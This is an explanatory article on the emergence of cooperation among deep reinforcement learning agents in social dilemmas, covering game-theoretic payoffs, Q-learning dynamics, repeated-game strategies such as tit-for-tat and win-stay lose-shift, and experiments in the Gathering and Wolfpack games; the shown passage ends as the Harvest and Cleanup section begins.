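# How cooperation emerges among deep reinforcement learning agents: ideas from psychology and game theory, and the evidence

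## Social dilemmas, learning agents and what it means for cooperation to emerge

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by acting selfishly, or fears being exploited, yet all do better if all cooperate. Fisheries are a standard example: each boat earns more by catching more, but if every boat does so, the stock collapses. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, list the atmosphere, public infrastructure, education and health care as goods that raise the same problem. Participants cooperate when they accept some personal loss or risk for the joint benefit, and defect when they act for themselves to the group's detriment.

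Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge (2024), in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas*, date the first research on how players learn in such games to 1958. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, introduced a newer kind of player, the deep reinforcement learning agent, a program that chooses actions with a neural network and adjusts the network by trial and error. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, write that training each agent to maximise its own reward is unlikely to produce good results for the group, and that some additional mechanism is typically necessary. Much of the research since 2017 has been a search for such a mechanism.

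### Four payoffs and two reasons to defect

The smallest social dilemma has two players with two choices each, and four payoffs define it. R (reward) is what each player earns when both cooperate, and P (punishment) is what each earns when both defect. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector earns T (temptation) and the cooperator earns S (the sucker's payoff). Leibo and colleagues use R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

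| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, a player earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns 1 more either way, so two players who reason like this end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

Leibo and colleagues call a two-player game a social dilemma when its payoffs satisfy these inequalities:

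- R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S: cooperating with a cooperator beats cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R, or P > S, or both.

The last line holds the two reasons to defect. If T > R, a player can profit by exploiting a cooperator, and the usual name for this is greed. If P > S, a player who cooperates risks doing worse than under mutual defection, and the name for this is fear. The words carry no claim about emotion. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, for instance, uses them strictly for the payoff differences T − R and P − S. Both are 1 in the matrix above. Two other well-known games have only one of them each:

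| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, where cooperating means swerving. Mutual defection is the worst result for both, so a player who is sure the partner will defect does best to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or catch a hare alone, and the only reason to choose the hare is doubt that the other hunter will cooperate. If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating in Chicken earns 1 + 2q on average and defecting earns 4q, so cooperating is better only when q is below one half. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating earns 4q on average and defecting earns 1 + 2q, so cooperating is better only when q is above one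 half.

How often learners cooperate at the start can therefore determine whether they end up cooperating. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* analyses two learning agents in a Stag Hunt. If both began by cooperating more than half the time, they moved to full cooperation, and if both began below half, they moved to full defection. Optimistic learners could start somewhat below half and still end up cooperating.

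Researchers once disagreed about whether all three games count as social dilemmas. Fatima and colleagues recount that Robyn Dawes, in the 1970s, required defection to be the better choice whatever the partner does, a condition that only the Prisoner's Dilemma meets. Wim Liebrand dropped that requirement in 1983, and most of the literature has followed him. The difference matters when reading experiments, because a report that agents "learned to cooperate in a social dilemma" is a much stronger result in a Prisoner's Dilemma than in a Stag Hunt, where cooperating with a cooperator is already in an agent's own interest.

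For the Prisoner's Dilemma above, one short formula does most of the work. Suppose a player cooperates with probability p and the partner with probability q, independently. The four outcomes then have probabilities pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q), and the player's expected payoff from one round is

3pq + 0·p(1 − q) + 4(1 − p)q + 1·(1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p + 3q.

The terms in pq cancel, so cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. This is the donation game, in which, as *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* describes it, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give a larger benefit b to the co-player (the other agent or person in the game, partner or rival). Here c is 1 and b is 3, with 1 added to every payoff to avoid negative numbers. The pq terms cancel only because greed and fear are equal; with T = 5, a common choice elsewhere,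 a term in pq would remain.

By the same reasoning, the partner's expected payoff is 1 − q + 3p, so the two together earn 2 + 2p + 2q. This total, the collective return, is the usual measure of success in experiments with groups of agents. It ranges from 2 under mutual defection to 6 under mutual cooperation, but it doesn't show how the payoff is divided. Du and colleagues mention alternatives that take the division into account, such as the reward of the worst-off agent or the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality.

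### How an agent learns, and what changes when several learn at once

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward, then repeats this many thousands or millions of times. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called the policy, which here is a neural network that takes the agent's observations as input. The agent learns by adjusting the policy to collect more reward over time. "Deep" refers to the network's many layers.

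Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: the quantity to maximise, known as the return, is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0 the agent is wholly short-sighted. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so that an agent with γ = 0.99 behaves as if it had about a hundred steps left. In a social dilemma the gain from defecting often comes at once and the damage later, so this one setting can decide whether restraint is worth anything to a selfish agent.

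There are two main ways to learn. An agent that learns by value estimates keeps, for each situation s and action a, a running estimate Q(s, a) of the return that will follow. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward the agent received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new situation s′, minus the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate α sets how far one error moves the estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one, because it can't learn about actions it never tries. Leibo and colleagues started their agents on purely random actions and lowered the random share to a tenth during training.

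Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The algorithm estimates which small change to the network's parameters would raise the expected return, makes that change, and repeats. Actions that preceded high returns become more probable. The gradient estimates are noisy, so many algorithms combine the two approaches and use learned values to steady the policy updates.

Both methods push an agent towards defection in single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The value estimates approach 3q for cooperating and 1 + 3q for defecting, so defecting is better by 1 whatever the partner does. For a policy-gradient learner, the slope of the payoff 1 − p + 3q with respect to its own p is −1, so each update lowers p. The partner's contribution, 3q, is by far the larger part of the payoff, but the agent can influence it only if the two meet repeatedly, since the partner may then respond to what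 the agent did before.

A further difficulty arises when several agents learn together. Most experiments begin with independent learners, which learn from their own experience and treat the other agents as part of their surroundings. Those surroundings keep changing because the other agents are learning too. Suppose the partner's q falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The average reward for defecting drops from 3.7 to 1.3, and for cooperating from 2.7 to 0.3. An agent that has lately only defected will have learned only that defecting now earns less. Its estimate for cooperating is still 2.7, so cooperating looks better until it tries it and learns otherwise. A value learner on its own, in a finite and unchanging world, provably finds the right values under mild conditions on the learning rate, but this guarantee is lost when several independent learners interact. Leibo and colleagues did not see this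 as a defect of their method, because people in real dilemmas also face partners who change, but it is a concern for anyone who wants a dependable algorithm.

Most of the experiments take place in worlds with more to them than a single table of payoffs, and the standard description of such a world is the Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function and a reward function for each player. In every state all players act at the same time. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, and it depends only on the present state and on what all the players just did. Each player's reward depends on the same two things. Usually every player observes only part of the state, such as the area around its own position. Player i tries to maximise its expected discounted reward,

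Vᵢ = E[Σ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)],

where aₜ stands for the actions of all players at step t. Leibo and colleagues wrote the definition for two players, and *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) has the same parts for any number. A payoff matrix is the special case with one state that everybody can observe. In larger games there is no button marked "cooperate". Cooperation is a property of a whole way of behaving, and the agents have to discover what it consists of as well as whether to do it.

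A Markov game can also describe a team, whose members all have the same reward function and so have no conflict of interest. If both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma receive the total payoff, 2 + 2p + 2q, each gains 2 by cooperating whatever the other does. It is still hard for agents that share one reward to tell which of them earned it, and some end up idle while others do the work, but no member profits at the team's expense. Du and colleagues use football to illustrate the boundary between a team and a social dilemma. Players who care only about winning will pass whenever a pass is best. If each player also gets a bonus for every goal they score, some will shoot when they should have passed, though their interests still largely agree with the team's. If the rival manager then offers a far larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, the players are in a social dilemma.

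### What the designer supplies

Proposals for getting selfish agents to cooperate draw on behavioural psychology and game theory. Psychology contributes motives such as a dislike of unequal shares, guilt, concern for reputation and the habit of repaying in kind. It is also relevant to how the agents learn. They correct their value estimates when outcomes differ from what was expected, and Barfuss and colleagues note that this process has a counterpart in humans and other animals. Game theory contributes the payoff matrix, the idea of an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone), and an account of how repetition, punishment or binding agreements change what is in a selfish player's interest. Psychology and learning experiments can help to fill gaps in game theory. Fatima and colleagues point out that equilibrium analysis often allows several outcomes without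 explaining which one the players will reach, and that real people sometimes cooperate where the theory predicts defection.

Designers choose which ideas to build into an experiment, wherever those ideas come from, and claims that cooperation "emerged" differ greatly in how much the designer built in. Researchers who model human societies have a reason to build in little, because an explanation explains more when it assumes less. Du and colleagues describe the search for "the minimal set of maximally general priors" as a common refrain in that work. Engineers who need cooperative machines can be less strict about how much they build in.

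A designer must supply at least a game and the reward that the game itself gives, known as extrinsic reward. If independent learners cooperate with only these, their cooperation is as fully learned as it can be, although someone still chose the game, the discount factor and the network.

A designer can also give an agent a motive by adding intrinsic reward, which arises inside the agent and represents something it is meant to care about. Suppose each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma receives its own payoff plus w times its partner's. Cooperating instead of defecting then changes its reward by −1 + 3w, so for any w above one third, cooperation is the better choice whatever the partner does. The designer has then removed the dilemma, and a matrix game has nothing of interest left to learn. But agents in a large Markov game may still have plenty to learn, because they must find out which behaviour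 helps others.

A third kind of input leaves the reward selfish and changes the learning rule. A learning-aware agent takes into account that its own behaviour changes what its co-players learn. If a small rise in its own p raises the partner's q by k times as much, its payoff changes by −1 + 3k per unit of p, ignoring the delay before the partner responds. Cooperating is therefore better when k exceeds one third, the same threshold as before. This time the result depends on the partner, because k is zero if the partner never responds, and defection then remains the better choice.

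Rules and institutions can encourage cooperation from outside the agents. A fine f on every defection makes cooperating worth −1 + f relative to defecting, so any fine above 1 makes cooperating the better choice. Reputation systems and contracts can have a similar effect. *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond* (Mu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) separates intrinsic from external motivations for cooperation. Under that distinction, an added motive is intrinsic and an enforced fine is external. How much an institution leaves for the agents to learn depends on who operates it. Agents that obey a fine built into the game have learned to avoid a penalty. If they must decide whether to give up reward to punish a defector, or whether to sign a contract, that new choice can itself be a social dilemma.

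Finally, a designer can train the behaviour directly, by rewarding the cooperative act itself or by having the agent copy examples of it. Cooperation during training then shows only that the training worked. Any interesting evidence has to come from other tests, such as games with different payoffs or partners the agent has never met.

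## What game theory and small models predict for learning agents

The payoff 1 − p + 3q falls as a player's own probability of cooperating, p, rises, whatever the partner's probability, q. A learner without memory that adjusts p to raise its own payoff in single rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore drifts to full defection. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) started pairs of learners with a one-in-four chance of cooperating and found that they learned to defect unless an outside agent added rewards and punishments to the game.

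The argument has two gaps. Some learners don't follow the slope of their payoff, and many pairs meet more than once.

### Cooperation without memory

Some value learners cooperate in the single-round game only because of the estimates they start with. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed two Q-learners, agents that use the rule for updating Q(s, a) given earlier. They proved that mutual defection is the only true equilibrium of the donation game, however much the agents explore. Yet two agents that start with the same optimistic estimates can end up cooperating most of the time.

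This happens because an agent corrects its estimate for an action only when it takes that action. While both agents mostly cooperate, each rarely checks what defecting would earn. When defecting does come to look better, both switch, and the payoff from defecting drops sharply. Their estimates for cooperating still reflect the period when both mostly cooperated, so both switch back. The pair stays near the point where the two estimates are equal, provided that each agent acts at random less than a fraction 1 − √(c/b) of the time. For a cost c of 1 and a benefit b of 3, that is about 42%. Geng and colleagues attribute this behavior to too little exploration and biased estimates, since either agent would still earn more by defecting.

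In 2002 the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache studied a different kind of learner, drawn from psychology. It has an aspiration level, a payoff that counts as good enough, and becomes more likely to repeat an action that earned more than this level and less likely to repeat one that earned less. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) replicated the model with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and an aspiration level of 2. The agent converts each payoff into a stimulus between −1 and 1. With these payoffs, the stimulus is +1 for exploiting the partner, +½ for mutual cooperation, −½ for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. A positive stimulus s moves the probability of the chosen action a fraction l·s of the way to 1, where l is the learning rate. A negative stimulus reduces that probability by the fraction l·|s|.

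Mutual cooperation therefore raises p, and so does mutual defection, because it disappoints both players. The two unequal outcomes lower p, since the exploiter is satisfied with defecting and the victim is dissatisfied with cooperating. If both players have the same p, these effects cancel on average when p² + p = ½, or p ≈ 0.37. In individual runs p fluctuates around that value, but a streak of mutual cooperation can raise it well above 0.37. With l = ½, each round of mutual cooperation closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 1, so three in a row take p from 0.37 to 0.73. Once both players reach p = 1 they stay there, because each earns 3 in every round and expects only 2.

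Flache and Macy (2002) call this "stochastic collusion" and found it in a second learning model, though under assumptions that limit how far it generalises. In some of Macy and Flache's experiments, every run locked into cooperation. The result depends heavily on the aspiration level, which the designer chose. If it were above 3, mutual cooperation would also fall short of it, and the players would not settle there. Mutual defection would satisfy players with a level below 1, so they could also lock into defection. Izquierdo and colleagues also found that occasional mistakes in choosing an action can change the dynamics dramatically.

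### Repeated play and the folk theorem

None of these learners can make its behaviour depend on what its partner did. That ability also matters for people. Izquierdo and colleagues recount that many people learn to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, although most reinforcement-learning models of human play predicted otherwise. In 2001, Ido Erev and Alvin Roth traced this wrong prediction to models that could learn only single actions, not strategies for the repeated game.

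Repetition doesn't help selfish players cooperate if both know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so they defect in it. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If the game has no known end, a player has to weigh the immediate gain from defecting against later losses, discounted by a factor γ.

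Suppose both players follow the grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until anyone defects and then defecting forever. A player that keeps cooperating earns R in every round, worth R/(1 − γ) in total. A player that defects now earns T once and P in every later round, worth T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ), which rearranges to γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

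For payoffs of 4, 3 and 1, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. If γ is the chance of another round, a game that lasts 1.5 rounds on average is long enough. In the donation game, the threshold is c/b.

The folk theorem generalises this calculation. If players value the future enough, there is an equilibrium for every combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself against hostile partners. A player in this Prisoner's Dilemma can always guarantee itself 1 by defecting, so steady cooperation at 3 each can be an equilibrium outcome, but so can arrangements that give both players barely more than 1.

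Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor, because cooperating with a partner that always defects lowers a player's payoff by 1 now and brings nothing later. The folk theorem therefore shows that selfish players can sustain cooperation once they have it, but not whether learners who start elsewhere will find it. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* lists four kinds of symmetric equilibrium even among players who remember only one round: both cooperate, both defect, they alternate, or each uses a strategy that fixes the other's payoff whatever the other does.

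### Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift

Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated game, is much milder than the grim trigger. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Its reputation comes from winning two tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran between computer programs. According to Tesfatsion's *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (2003), the first had fourteen entries, each of which played 200 rounds against every other entry and against a copy of itself. The second drew sixty-two entries from people who all knew the results of the first.

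Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, uses the player's own payoff instead. The player repeats its last move after a good payoff (4 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0). Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund argued in 1993 that this strategy outperforms tit-for-tat. The table shows each strategy's next move after each possible outcome of the last round, with the player's own move first (C for cooperate, D for defect). It includes lose-shift, an unstable strategy that appears later as a stage in learning.

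| Strategy | After C, C | After C, D | After D, C | After D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | D | D | C |
| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C |

The strategies differ most after a mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round while the first returns to cooperating, and they keep taking turns exploiting each other. Their average payoff drops from 3 to 2 until one of them makes another mistake. Two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect in the round after the mistake, get a low payoff, and go back to cooperating. Two grim-trigger players never return to mutual cooperation.

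However, a permanent defector can exploit the forgiveness of win-stay, lose-shift. The strategy alternates between cooperating and defecting against such an opponent and earns only ½ per round on average, while the defector earns 2½. Baumann notes another remedy for runs of retaliation, a generous tit-for-tat that sometimes cooperates after a defection.

### Q-learners that remember one round

Axelrod's entrants wrote their strategies by hand. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked whether Q-learners could learn good strategies instead. They varied how much history the agents saw, how long they explored, and whether they stored their estimates in a lookup table or a recurrent neural network, which can in principle retain information from arbitrarily far back. Every version learned to play optimally against a fixed tit-for-tat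 partner, but all of them had difficulty with another learner, which kept changing and, unlike tit-for-tat, had no built-in policy that encouraged cooperation. Agents with longer histories, lookup tables and longer exploration did best.

The analysis by Geng and colleagues helps explain why playing against tit-for-tat can teach an agent to cooperate but not to play tit-for-tat itself. Against a tit-for-tat partner, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 3 in the next round, whatever happened before. An agent with a discount factor γ above 1/3 should therefore always cooperate, and an agent with γ below 1/3 should always defect. Either way, its best reply doesn't depend on the partner's last move, so two learners have no reason to settle on tit-for-tat. Unconditional cooperation isn't stable either, because each agent could then defect without losing any later payoff.

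Geng and colleagues found that, for Q-learners with one round of memory and little exploration, only three strategies can be stable when both players use them: always defect, the grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. Always defect is stable at any γ. The grim trigger requires γ > c/b, which is the 1/3 derived above. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the punishment lasts only one round, so a defector earns 4 and then 1 instead of 3 and 3. Cooperating is better if 3 + 3γ > 4 + γ, which gives γ > 1/2, or γ > c/(b − c) in general.

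Exploration changes these limits. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the formulas of Geng and colleagues give win-stay, lose-shift a threshold discount factor of about 0.65 when agents choose at random 10% of the time, and about 0.89 when they do so 20% of the time. Above roughly 23%, no discount factor is high enough. Grim trigger also has an upper limit, about 0.97 at 10% exploration. Above that limit, an agent this patient that is stuck in mutual defection does better to cooperate and wait for its partner to cooperate by accident, because that would restart cooperation for both.

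None of these conditions determines which stable pair the learners will reach. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learners can get from permanent defection to win-stay, lose-shift. The agents remember one round and learn in self-play, where both players act from the same table of estimates. The values below come from applying the paper's conditions to the payoffs used here, with γ = 0.6.

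At the start, both players defect after every outcome, and the last round was mutual defection. As they keep defecting, their estimate of the value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards 1/(1 − γ) = 2.5, the value of mutual defection forever. Their estimate for cooperating after mutual defection doesn't change, because neither player tries it. If that estimate started above 2.5, it eventually becomes the higher of the two, and both players cooperate.

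The players have now learned to cooperate after mutual defection (lose-shift), but they still defect after mutual cooperation, so the two outcomes alternate. Their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 4.375, the value of continuing to alternate. If their estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started between 4.375 and 7.5, it eventually becomes the higher of the two, and the players cooperate from then on. The number of rounds each stage takes is proportional to 1/α, where α is the learning rate.

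The designer adds no social motive, but the agents' cooperation depends heavily on two design choices, optimistic starting estimates and self-play. Cooperating once against a permanent defector is worth 1.5, while the proof requires an agent that starts by valuing it at more than 2.5 and less than 4.375. In self-play, both players share a table, so they switch to cooperation in the same round and the first attempt earns 3. An agent with its own table might switch alone and earn 0.

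Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to agents that explore. If exploration and the learning rate are small enough, the agents reach either "win-stay, lose-shift" or "lose-shift" with a probability arbitrarily close to 1. The theorem classes lose-shift as cooperative, although two players who use it cooperate only every other round. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, agents cooperated more often when they explored less and learned more slowly. They never cooperated when they took the action they valued less a fifth of the time.

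Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their proof. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two separate Q-learners with one round of memory. They also found that concern for future rewards, little exploration and a small learning rate favour cooperation. According to Bertrand and colleagues, these learners move between several strategies but play win-stay, lose-shift most of the time. When learners set prices for rival sellers, economists call the same outcome collusion.

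Tit-for-tat does appear when agents learn which whole strategy to use. Geng and colleagues let a population choose among 100 strategies, each defined by the probability of cooperating after the co-player cooperated and the probability of cooperating after it defected. The population first moved towards permanent defection. Tit-for-tat then helped it out of defection, before giving way to a generous version that cooperated after about a quarter of defections. After that, the population cycled among three strategies while cooperation stayed close to complete.

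### Environments that change, reputations and groups

Agents need not remember what a partner did if the state of their environment depends on it. Geng and colleagues analysed a donation game with two states. Cooperating gives the partner a benefit b_A in the productive state A and a smaller benefit b_B in the degraded state B. The cost c of cooperating is the same in both. The next state is A if both agents cooperate and B if either defects. Each agent sees only the current state.

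If an agent defects once against a partner that always cooperates, it saves c now but spends the next round in B, where its partner's cooperation is worth b_A − b_B less than in A. Always cooperating in both states is therefore stable when γ > c/(b_A − b_B). With benefits of 5 and 2 and a cost of 1, the threshold is 1/3. Unconditional cooperation could never be stable in the ordinary repeated game, where only a partner's retaliation can deter defection. Here the move to B deters it instead. Agents also have a reason to cooperate in B, because that is how they return to A.

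The same method covers reputation and larger groups. In the reputation model, agents meet changing partners and see a partner's reputation with probability q. Agents earn a good reputation by cooperating and a bad one by defecting. In the group model, k players each decide whether to contribute c to a common pot. The pot is multiplied by r_A in a prosperous state or r_B in a degraded one, then divided equally among all k players. The group is more likely to fall into the degraded state when more players defect, and it can leave that state only if everyone cooperates.

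| Setting | Cooperative behaviour | Stable with little exploration if |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated game | Grim trigger | γ > c/b |
| Repeated game | Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) |
| Reputation | Cooperate only with partners seen as good | γq > c/b |
| Changing environment | Cooperate in both states | γ > c/(b_A − b_B) |
| Group in a changing environment | Cooperate in both states | k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B), where γ(r_A − r_B) ≥ 1 |

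In every row, cooperation becomes easier to sustain as γ rises. A higher γ can also make up for other weaknesses, but only up to a point. If agents see reputations half the time, they need a γ twice as high, and no γ below 1 is enough when q is smaller than c/b. In the group game with factors of 2.8 and 1.2, the largest group that can sustain cooperation has four members, however patient they are, because each member of a larger group has too little influence on the state.

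The rows differ in how much the designer fixes in advance. The reputation condition holds for agents that must defect against partners with a bad reputation and learn only how to treat partners with a good one. The designer also sets the rule that assigns reputations. In the repeated game, the agents have to learn how to respond to every outcome, including when to punish.

Permanent defection remains stable in the repeated game and in both changing environments as exploration becomes rare, so patience alone doesn't get agents out of it. Geng and colleagues found that chance in the learning process can get them out. Their agents update from batches of B recorded interactions, and the random error in an update shrinks in proportion to 1/√B. In a Stag Hunt that began with everyone defecting, agents with small batches soon moved to cooperation, while agents with large batches kept defecting.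 Noise can push agents in either direction, but they leave defection more readily than cooperation if R + S > T + P, which means that cooperating is the better choice against a partner equally likely to cooperate or defect.

### From tables to networks

These results concern agents that have two actions and distinguish at most a handful of situations. In the proof by Bertrand and colleagues, the agent has eight estimates, one for each action after each of four outcomes, and most stay constant while one or two change. A deep network instead uses the same parameters to produce its estimates for many situations, so a correction after mutual defection can also change what the agent does after mutual cooperation. A designer also cannot simply set the optimistic starting values, because a network's initial estimates come from random weights.

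The proofs also simplify the learning process. Geng and colleagues derive stability conditions for the average update, assuming that agents learn so slowly that the game settles into a steady pattern between updates. To treat noise, they assume that each agent draws independent samples from a large store of experience. Even the guarantee for a single Q-learner covers only finite environments, and for deep Q-learning Du and colleagues cite success in practice instead.

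Bertrand and colleagues also trained a small deep Q-network, first against a random partner for 500 iterations and then against itself, while its exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01. It switched from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift at around iteration 6,000. The network chose between two actions in only four situations, so the experiment supports the proof but doesn't test whether the result holds in a larger environment.

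The thresholds are also harder to meet in large games, because they apply to the discount factor per round, not per step. In a Markov game, one act of exploitation and the response to it may take many steps, and if they take n steps, the discount factor per round is γⁿ. An agent with γ = 0.99 would seem very patient, but γⁿ falls below 1/2 when n exceeds 68 and below 1/3 when n exceeds 109. If the agent needs a few hundred steps to notice that a neighbour has been overfishing and respond, its discount factor per round is too low to meet either threshold.

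## The test games, and what agents do in them when paid only for themselves

A payoff matrix gives each player two ready-made actions, cooperate and defect. In 2017 Leibo and colleagues argued that real dilemmas are rarely like this, because cooperation and defection take time and come in degrees. People also usually see some of what the others are doing, but never all of it, while they decide what to do themselves.

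Leibo and colleagues called a Markov game of this kind a sequential social dilemma. Their definition requires a game, a set of cooperating policies and a separate set of defecting ones. To sort the policies, a researcher chooses a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and sets two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold cooperate, policies above the higher one defect, and those in between belong to neither set. The payoffs R, P, S and T are now long-run returns. R, for example, is what each player collects over the whole game when both follow cooperating policies. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting state, the four returns satisfy the same inequalities as the payoffs in a matrix-game dilemma.

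Nobody can work out these returns on paper for a large game, so the researchers estimated them by simulation. The result is an empirical payoff matrix, which they obtained as follows:

1. Train some agents in versions of the game that favour cooperation and others in versions that favour defection. This supplies the two sets of policies.
2. Pick the version of the game to classify, draw policies from the two sets, and let them play one episode against each other.
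3. Enter the two players' returns in the matching cell: both cooperate, both defect, or one of each.
4. Repeat until the average in every cell settles.
5. Check the averages against the inequalities.

The matrix describes only the choice between the sampled policies. Different training conditions or thresholds would give different policies, which might make the same game look like a different dilemma.

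### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two players move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 each. A collected apple grows back after a fixed delay. Players can also fire a beam straight ahead, and a player hit twice leaves the game for a set number of steps. A hit earns nothing, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples alone while the other player is out. The researchers measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both players were in the game.

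Each agent was a deep Q-network that received a picture of the area up to 15 squares ahead and 10 squares to each side. It chose among eight actions: stepping in any of four directions, turning left or right, firing, and standing still. The network was small, with two hidden layers of 32 units. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, and the agents trained for 40 million steps.

The agents became highly aggressive where apples grew back slowly or where a hit removed the rival for a long time. Where apples were plentiful or removal was brief, they mostly left each other alone. These differences appeared early in training and largely persisted, and when an agent's rate of firing changed later, it almost always rose. The agents and their reward were the same in every run, so the differences in aggression came from two environment settings, how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit removed a rival.

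The peaceful agents then served as cooperators and the aggressive ones as defectors in the empirical payoff matrix. Most versions of Gathering that were dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed arises because an aggressive player can remove a peaceful rival and take every apple. Fear arises because two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets that time.

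In Wolfpack, two agents (the wolves) chase prey. When one touches it, every wolf within the capture radius receives a reward. The reward includes a team bonus if both are there, because a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus was larger or the radius wider. Some met first and then chased the prey together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner before catching it. Depending on the bonus and the radius, the empirical payoff matrix was a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Chicken or a Stag Hunt.

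The researchers also changed the agents while leaving the games alone:

| Change to the agent | Effect in Gathering | Effect in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor (more patience) | More aggression | More lone hunting |
| Larger store of recent experience to learn from | Less aggression | Less lone hunting |
| Larger neural network | More aggression | Less lone hunting |

Leibo and colleagues explain the opposite effects of network size by which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. In Gathering, a peaceful agent can almost ignore the other player, but an attacker has to aim at a moving target. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter can ignore its partner, but joint hunting takes coordination. A larger network makes it easier to learn the harder behaviour, which is defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a plain-language account of the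 work by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), adds that larger networks were more aggressive at every level of scarcity. The explanation fits the results, though it rests on the rules of the games and not on a separate measurement of difficulty. The results do show that a payoff matrix can leave out something important, since network size can have opposite effects in two games that both reduce to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

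### Why patient agents defected more

In the theory of repeated games, patience helps to sustain cooperation because a defector gains at once and loses later. Patience can have the opposite effect in Gathering, where an attacker spends time chasing and aiming now and collects the extra apples later. Suppose an attack takes as long as collecting one apple, and then brings an extra tenth of an apple per step for 25 steps. Those extra apples are worth 2.2 apples now to an agent with γ = 0.99, which therefore gains by attacking, but only 0.9 to an agent with γ = 0.9, which loses. Leibo and colleagues offer the delayed gain as the likely reason for the result in Gathering, but they give no similar explanation for the patient wolves that hunted alone.

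The theory also assumes that players can respond to what their partner did before. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) point out that an agent can't make its cooperation conditional on its partner's past behavior if it acts only on the current observation and that observation doesn't show how the partner has behaved. The networks in Gathering acted on the current view, so their patience gave them a reason to invest in attacks but no way to deter them.

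### Harvest and Cleanup

Gathering and Wolfpack have two players. Dilemmas in larger groups are broadly of two kinds: commons dilemmas, in which people must refrain from using up something they share, and public goods dilemmas, in which they must give up something of their own to provide a shared benefit. The games Harvest and Cleanup have become the standard examples.

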